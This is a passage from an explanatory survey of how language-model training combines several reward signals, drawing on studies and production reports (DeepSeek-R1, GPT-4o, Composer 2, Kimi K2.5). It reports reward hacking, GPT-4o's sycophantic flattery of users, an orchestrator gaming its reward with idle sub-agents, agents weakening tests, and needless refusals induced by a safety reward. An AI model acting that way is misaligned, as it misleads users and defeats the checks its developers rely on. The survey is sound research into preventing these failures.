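As search picks from more responses, an average of several scores becomes unreliable more slowly than a single score. Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the highest-scoring of $K$ responses overstates quality, on average, by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ describes the spread of the error in the averaged score. This limit excludes any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the limit by 73%. Halving $v$ lowers it by 29%, but squaring the number of candidates cancels that gain. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare and that the judges stay as accurate on the responses the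 search finds. The second assumption is doubtful when a policy trains against the judges.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

ArmoRM, a public reward model, produces 19 scores and then combines them. An informal 2026 analysis of 1,600 responses found a rank correlation of 0.943 between its helpfulness and correctness scores, and 0.863 between its safety and honesty scores. The 19 scores therefore probably amount to far fewer than 19 separate measurements.

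These figures don't show whether the scores share errors. A wrong answer is rarely helpful, so even perfect measures of helpfulness and correctness would be strongly correlated. Conversely, the helpfulness and safety models might both overrate any answer that ends with a stock disclaimer, yet their scores might show no correlation because refusals score low on helpfulness and high on safety. To measure errors, researchers need a trusted label for each response.

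*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used such labels to study language models that judge which of two responses is better. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Three leading commercial models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

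Wrong labels may explain some of this. If a label is wrong, three accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but wrong labels would matter more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

The correlation between the errors of commercial models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six commercial ones as judges roughly doubled the independent evidence. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

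*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* offers some evidence for greater independence. The 2026 paper compared the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking rubric criteria. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Low overlap is encouraging but doesn't establish independence, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often the models are wrong. If overlap means the share of all errors that two models have in common, independent models would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time.

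Attempts to correct for shared errors by changing how judges are combined have had mixed results. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared blind spots among 18 models from six families. A three-judge panel was more accurate when dependent judges were given less weight than when it used majority voting. Hossain and colleagues tried two methods of discounting shared errors on eight factuality datasets, and neither beat a simple majority vote. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges and found that none of five alternatives to the plain average, including the minimum, chose detectably better answers, but the test was weak because only 3% of the answers were correct.

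### Helpfulness and harmlessness inside a reward model

All those judges did the same job, so the results apply most directly to ensembles. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied different goals by training 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, a third on helpfulness, a third on harmlessness and a third on both. The table shows how often each kind scored the better response higher on five tests.

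| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest prompts that call for refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest prompts that call for an answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Spotting superficially helpful answers (LLMBar, Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

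Across all the published tests, models trained on both goals averaged 61% on harmlessness, compared with 71% for those trained on harmlessness alone. They averaged 50% on helpfulness, compared with 51% for those trained on helpfulness alone. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret such losses as interference between the goals.

On XSTest, the harmlessness models almost always scored the refusal higher, and the helpfulness models almost always scored the answer higher. The two kinds of model therefore made their mistakes on different prompts, but combining their scores wouldn't show which prompts deserve a refusal. Requiring high scores from both would reject nearly every response, and the result of adding the scores would depend on which model gave the larger margin. Only the models trained on both goals did better than guessing on both sets of prompts.

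Tanwar and Atanasova also counted the comparisons that at least one of the two specialists got right. The models trained on both goals got 62% of these right on harmlessness and 57% on helpfulness. This standard is demanding because it includes every comparison on which the specialists disagree, since one of them must be right.

To find the source of the conflict, the researchers looked at neurons, the units whose activity a network combines to produce its score. For each goal, they selected the 10% of neurons that were most active on its data and set their activity to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. The improvement suggests that zeroing the neurons did more than cause general damage.

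About half of the selected neurons were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. In models trained on both goals, switching off the shared neurons lowered harmlessness by 10 points and helpfulness by 4.4. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the model trained on both goals. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialists tended to change the results in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests, the changes showed little pattern. This is reasonable evidence that the goals compete inside a small network, and gives developers a reason to train separate reward models. It doesn't show whether separate models would make the same mistakes. They might, since developers often start them from the same pretrained model.

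### Why accurate signals can still be gamed

Theoretical work suggests that separate errors would not be enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan, because ignoring the kitchen creates some ties but never puts a worse plan ahead of a better one.

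That changes when the robot can act at random, as a language model does when it samples responses. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem applies to a sum, minimum, product or gate applied to each response, because each of these still produces a single reward.

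The definition is very strict, as the researchers acknowledge. A single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, useful unhackable proxies exist. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly every combined reward, but developers can't use it to predict how much a particular combination will be gamed.

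*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how a proxy can do serious harm by leaving something out. It models a content recommender with four effects that people value: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, but attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

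Suppose revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being all start at 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. The system then maximizes only revenue and engagement, and no effect can fall below zero. Those two rise to 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. This happens even though neither signal contains any error, because diversity and well-being use up resources and earn no reward.

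Adding diversity to the reward raises the total to 17.3, and adding well-being brings it back to 20. This is a better argument for combining different signals than independent errors are, because each new signal protects a quality that training might otherwise sacrifice. The protection is incomplete if the reward omits any valued quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level. Roughly, the conditions are that improving one quality eventually sacrifices more value than it adds, and that an omitted quality can fall far enough.

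Length limits and limited training create some such trade-offs for language models, but not always, since an honest answer can also be helpful. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise, which is consistent with this pattern.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the unmeasured qualities at their current levels and updating the proxy as training proceeds. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible outcome. A KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy because it keeps the whole policy close to its starting point. Collecting fresh human comparisons between rounds resembles the second, but it works only if annotators notice what has got worse.

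### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, accept that the proxy is wrong and try to limit the damage. They assume that it has a known correlation, $\kappa$, with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. Many possible true rewards fit that description. The method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them, which amounts to maximizing

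$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy, rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one under the starting policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average under the new policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. The result is a lower bound on the true improvement, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

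Suppose training raises the average proxy reward to 1 and $\chi^2$ to 2. If $\kappa$ is 0.9, the bound is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46, so the policy must have improved. If $\kappa$ is 0.4, it is 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so the policy may have got worse. The weaker the correlation, the less the policy can safely change to earn more proxy reward.

This approach doesn't require several signals or independent errors, and it can allow for qualities the proxy omits. The researchers tested it on traffic control, glucose monitoring, watering tomatoes, RLHF and a simulated pandemic, where the true reward included a political cost that the proxy ignored. They compared it with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which trains on the proxy itself and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their method had better worst-case results than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward.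 They also drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic simulations. Over a wide range of correlations, their main method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

The RLHF test used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy, and its worst-case result was lower than the new method's.

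The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it directly optimizes that measure. Developers don't know $\kappa$, and the researchers chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trial. The guarantee fails if the policy develops behaviour the starting policy never showed, since the correlation gives no information about such behaviour. Still, the results support limiting how far a policy moves when its proxy is poor. Developers could apply the method to a combined reward.

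### A program check beside a learned score

A program and a learned model are more likely to make separate mistakes than two learned models. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes earlier findings that rule-based checks rarely accept wrong answers but reject many correct ones, and that these false rejections get worse as the policy improves. Learned checks are vulnerable to reward hacking. For example, a program that expects "0.5" may reject "one half", while a learned model may accept a fluent derivation with the wrong result.

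Requiring answers to pass both the program and the learned model lets through fewer bad answers but rejects more good ones. Suppose the program accepts 1% of bad answers and 80% of good ones, and the learned model accepts 10% of bad answers and 95% of good ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad answers and 76% of good ones pass both.

Afrin and Shihab also favour pairing an exact check with a learned judge to estimate how many errors a panel shares, because two related language models may be wrong for the same reasons. In their tests, the scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Learned scores may therefore be least dependable where no program can check the answer.

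Tests and a reward model can still miss the same fault. Code may pass every test and earn a high score for clarity while containing a security hole that no test covers and the reward model can't detect. The developer needs a security check to catch it.

Training can also make it harder to tell whether a check still works. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, counting an attempt as a success only if it had both a correct answer and the right format. The success rate per attempt rose from 30% to 65%, but the chance that the format checker scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure fell from 92% to 51%, barely better than guessing.

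The checker was still 99.5% accurate at spotting badly formatted answers, but few remained. The share of failed answers with the right format, $q$, rose from 16% before training to 96% afterwards. Even a perfect format checker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one when both are properly formatted, so its expected result is $1 - q/2$, which falls from 92% to 52%.

A developer who thought the low figure meant the checker was broken might retrain it on fresh responses, which would contain few formatting errors to learn from. In a related experiment on ECG data, this kind of retraining made a check less accurate on responses that didn't come from the current policy and led to more violations of the constraint it was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of failures the policy no longer produced prevented both problems.

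## Combined rewards in production training runs

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or from experiments designed to provoke a particular failure. Developers of widely used models also combine different kinds of reward, and some have published which ones they used and what went wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards for the last 400 steps

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned only from rule-based rewards. One reward checked the final answer, another checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the required format, and the two had equal weight. DeepSeek left out learned reward models because it had found that they were prone to reward hacking in large runs and that retraining them took a lot of compute. R1-Zero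 became good at mathematics and coding, but it was weak at tasks such as writing, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, with several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final round used this reward:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The first term is R1-Zero's rule-based reward. The second is a score from a learned reward model plus a format reward. The third is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. The formula describes a whole batch of prompts, and each prompt receives only the terms that apply to it.

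| Type of prompt | Main reward | Also added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding or logic | Program checks the answer | Format, language |
| General, from the helpfulness set | Helpfulness model | Format, language |
| General, from the safety set | Safety model | Format, language |

The helpfulness and safety scores therefore never conflict on the same response. As with Llama 2's tags, the result depends on sorting the prompts correctly. But R1's rule has no safety threshold, so it doesn't penalize answers to prompts from the helpfulness set for being unsafe.

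DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average preference. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths overall, to make the reward model less likely to favour long answers. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. In training, the helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning.

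DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. Adding it kept the model to one language and left its mathematics performance about the same, but made it slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

R1's training used GRPO, whose rescaling can give this small reward a large effect. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong but correctly formatted, and 15 have a language score of 1.00 while the other has 0.98. The attempt scoring 0.98 gets an advantage of −3.75, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among the 16.

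The final round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general prompts and the preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. The published evidence is a graph from training with the helpfulness reward model, which shows the reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls.

The graph shows that a higher reward did not mean a better model overall. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because the helpfulness model wasn't meant to measure coding, and a policy can lose one skill while training on another. Human ratings of the late, high-scoring responses would have shown whether they had also become worse answers. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the run in the graph still included coding problems checked by a program. If it did, coding got worse despite those checks.

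Using the preference rewards for only 400 steps is a form of early stopping. It limits the damage from the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

### GPT-4o: a new signal and a weaker old one

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

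OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training with many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

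OpenAI didn't publish its combining rule, but its reference to the signals' "relative weighting" suggests something like a weighted sum. In a sum, adding a new signal can change which response scores highest, even if the old signal still ranks the responses correctly. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. If feedback has half the weight, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.85.

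This can be called an aggregation failure if the feedback signal was meant to record what users like when they press the button. It may have done that accurately, and the fault was then in giving it too much influence. If it was meant to measure how good an answer was, the signal itself was biased, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

The causal explanation is OpenAI's own "early assessment", and the company published no run that removed only the feedback signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

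The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it.

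The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the added signal. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings should do well in a test based on their ratings. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

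Most of the fixes OpenAI announced concerned testing. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. On training, it said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and would steer the model away from sycophancy more explicitly. OpenAI did not give the old or new weights in either statement, or say whether the thumbs signal remained in use.

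### A reward that spread beyond its prompts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives better evidence about a single reward signal. It explains why several of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

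OpenAI had trained this playful "Nerdy" personality with a separate reward. To find the cause, it compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward tended to score the responses with creature words higher, presumably because it was scoring a verbal habit as playfulness.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. Some of the model's responses had gone into later fine-tuning data, which could have reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

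Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 both used different rewards for different types of prompt, but in each case one network learned from all of them, so behavior learned on one type of prompt can appear on another. This was mostly harmless in the goblin case, but a safety reward model that favored needless refusals on dangerous prompts could make the network refuse ordinary prompts needlessly too.

OpenAI's comparison of responses within a task is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The spread to other prompts is less certain, because OpenAI tracked it over training but didn't report a second run without the Nerdy reward.

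### Rewards added to repair other rewards

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, combines several rewards to train its commercial coding model, Composer 2. The main reward depends on the quality of the model's solution, and Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication. It also subtracts points when the model misuses tools, for example by creating to-do items and never finishing them.

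Cursor says it added further rewards in response to how the model behaved during training. For example, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools.

Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones. Its length penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

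where $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=2$, going from 1 to 2 units of effort costs 0.17 points, while going from 10 to 11 costs only 0.008. The penalty may have had something to do with the reasoning in comments. Thinking and tool use count separately towards $x$, so if thinking cost more per token, the model could save points by doing its thinking inside the code. Cursor doesn't give the weights or say what caused the behaviour.

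Cursor leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to avoid magnifying trivial differences, as in the language example above. This production run confirms that the problem is real, although the report gives no figures for it.

The model that Cursor started from, Kimi K2.5, had itself needed one reward to correct another. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a system in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among several sub-agents. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), writes the orchestrator's reward as

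$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards success at the whole task. The second rewards the use of sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything with a single agent. But the orchestrator can easily game this term by launching many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Kimi's developers call spurious parallelism. The third term therefore rewards sub-agents for finishing their assigned work.

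Kimi's developers reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only success at the task counted. This removes the incentive to launch idle sub-agents, provided the policy hasn't already lost the ability to do the task properly. According to the survey, Kimi's public report doesn't include how quickly the weights fell. The brevity weight in Li and colleagues' Lagrangian runs also fell to zero, but too late for the models to recover.

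The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar layered design for a coding agent. The main task score has the highest weight and is meant to stop the agent from weakening the tests or writing invalid code. A second layer penalizes abnormal behaviour even when the task succeeds, and a third gives partial credit to failed attempts so the agent can still learn from them.

### Programs beside learned graders

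Some developers combine different kinds of grader for the same qualities. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 was trained with three types of reward in its final reinforcement learning stage for general conversation (*GLM-5*, 2026). Rule-based rewards are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a single score give steady signals, but the policy can exploit superficial features that these models score highly. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. GLM-5's developers expected the mixture to offset each type's weaknesses.

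This division of labour is sensible and close to the 2016 hope for multiple rewards. But the description gives no weights or formula, so we can't tell whether a high score from the exploitable reward model could outweigh a failed rule. The developers call factual correctness a prerequisite for everything else, which suggests that a wrong answer gets no credit for its other qualities, but they don't say that the reward enforces this. They also trained on responses written by human experts, because optimizing on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic answers.

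*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as the output of a command. A language-model judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The judge's score makes up nine tenths of the reward and the program's score one tenth. The paper describes the program as an objective anchor that effectively reduces reward hacking.

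With these weights, the program check only weakly ties the reward to the truth. A wrong prediction that the judge rates 5 out of 5 earns 22.5 points, while a correct one rated 4 earns 18 + 2.5 = 20.5. The correct prediction wins only if the judge rates it above about 4.4. The program check can therefore break near-ties in favour of the truth, but it can't stop a policy from gaining reward by exploiting a serious weakness in the judge. Giving no reward to predictions that fail the check, where one exists, would prevent this, but nearly correct predictions would then earn nothing.

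### Whether to mix the rewards at all

By 2026 DeepSeek had stopped training one model on the whole mixture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company first trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own prompts and rewards for a field such as mathematics or coding. It then trained a single student model to imitate them, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely. The student writes its own responses, and training brings its probabilities closer to the specialists' by minimizing

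$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The weights have moved from the rewards to the teachers. If two teachers with equal weight advised on the same prompt, the ideal student would follow the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, suppose a choice between complying and refusing, where one teacher complies 90% of the time and the other 1%. The student would comply about 23% of the time, compared with 45.5% under a plain average, so a teacher that almost never does something has a strong influence. DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist relevant to each task, which should make such conflicts less common.

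This method avoids adding together scores from different kinds of reward, but it doesn't remove reward hacking. If a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the student would presumably learn the same behavior from it.

DeepSeek also stopped using the kind of reward model it had used for R1. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy now grades responses itself using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its grading and answering together. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but the survey of multi-agent training warns that a grader and a policy from the same family can drift together until the reward is uninformative.

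*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), by contrast, reports that training on many kinds of task at once was more stable and "less prone to reward hacking" than NVIDIA's earlier approach of training on them in stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run that still had a separate RLHF stage after training on tasks with checkable answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage that combined safety, chat and instruction following with mathematics and coding.

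GLM-5's developers kept separate stages but found that each could erode skills learned in the one before, so they finished by training the model to imitate its own earlier versions. DeepSeek blames mixed training for lost performance, while NVIDIA and GLM-5's developers blame staged training. The models, data and graders all differed, so the reports can't show which explanation is right. These mixtures also mostly combine different tasks, each with its own reward, which is easier than combining helpfulness and safety scores for one response.

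### What the disclosures leave out

OpenAI has published formulas for rule-based rewards and safe completions, but not for the full mixture behind ChatGPT. Its accounts of sycophancy and goblins don't give the complete list of signals, their weights, the combining rule or how training rescaled the scores. Without these details, outsiders can't tell why GPT-4o became sycophantic, and each possible cause would need a different fix. The thumbs signal might have had too large a weight, or its scores might have varied more than the primary signal's, giving it more influence. Flattery might also have been easier to learn than candour.

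Cursor names its extra rewards but doesn't disclose how it weights them. Developers of open-weight models also leave out details about their rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* found signs of rubric-like criteria in the training of several production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, but noted that developers often document these practices only in part.

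The published cases are also selective, because developers tend to write about failures that users noticed or that the developers fixed. A hack that nobody spotted won't appear in a technical report, and a reward mixture that prevented a hack may not either.

To isolate the effect of combining rewards, a developer would need to train copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, some with a single reward and others with several, and evaluate them all on a measure not used in training. For GPT-4o, at least one copy would need to include the changes to memory and data but leave out the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Production runs are expensive, and developers have little commercial reason to repeat one with a reward they expect to be worse.

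DeepSeek's test of its language reward comes close, but it used a much smaller model than R1. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares a base model trained on a mixture of domains with versions each trained on a single domain. The mixed version improved in every domain, but less than the single-domain versions did. Conflict between the rewards could explain the gap, but the mixed version may also have had less training in each domain.
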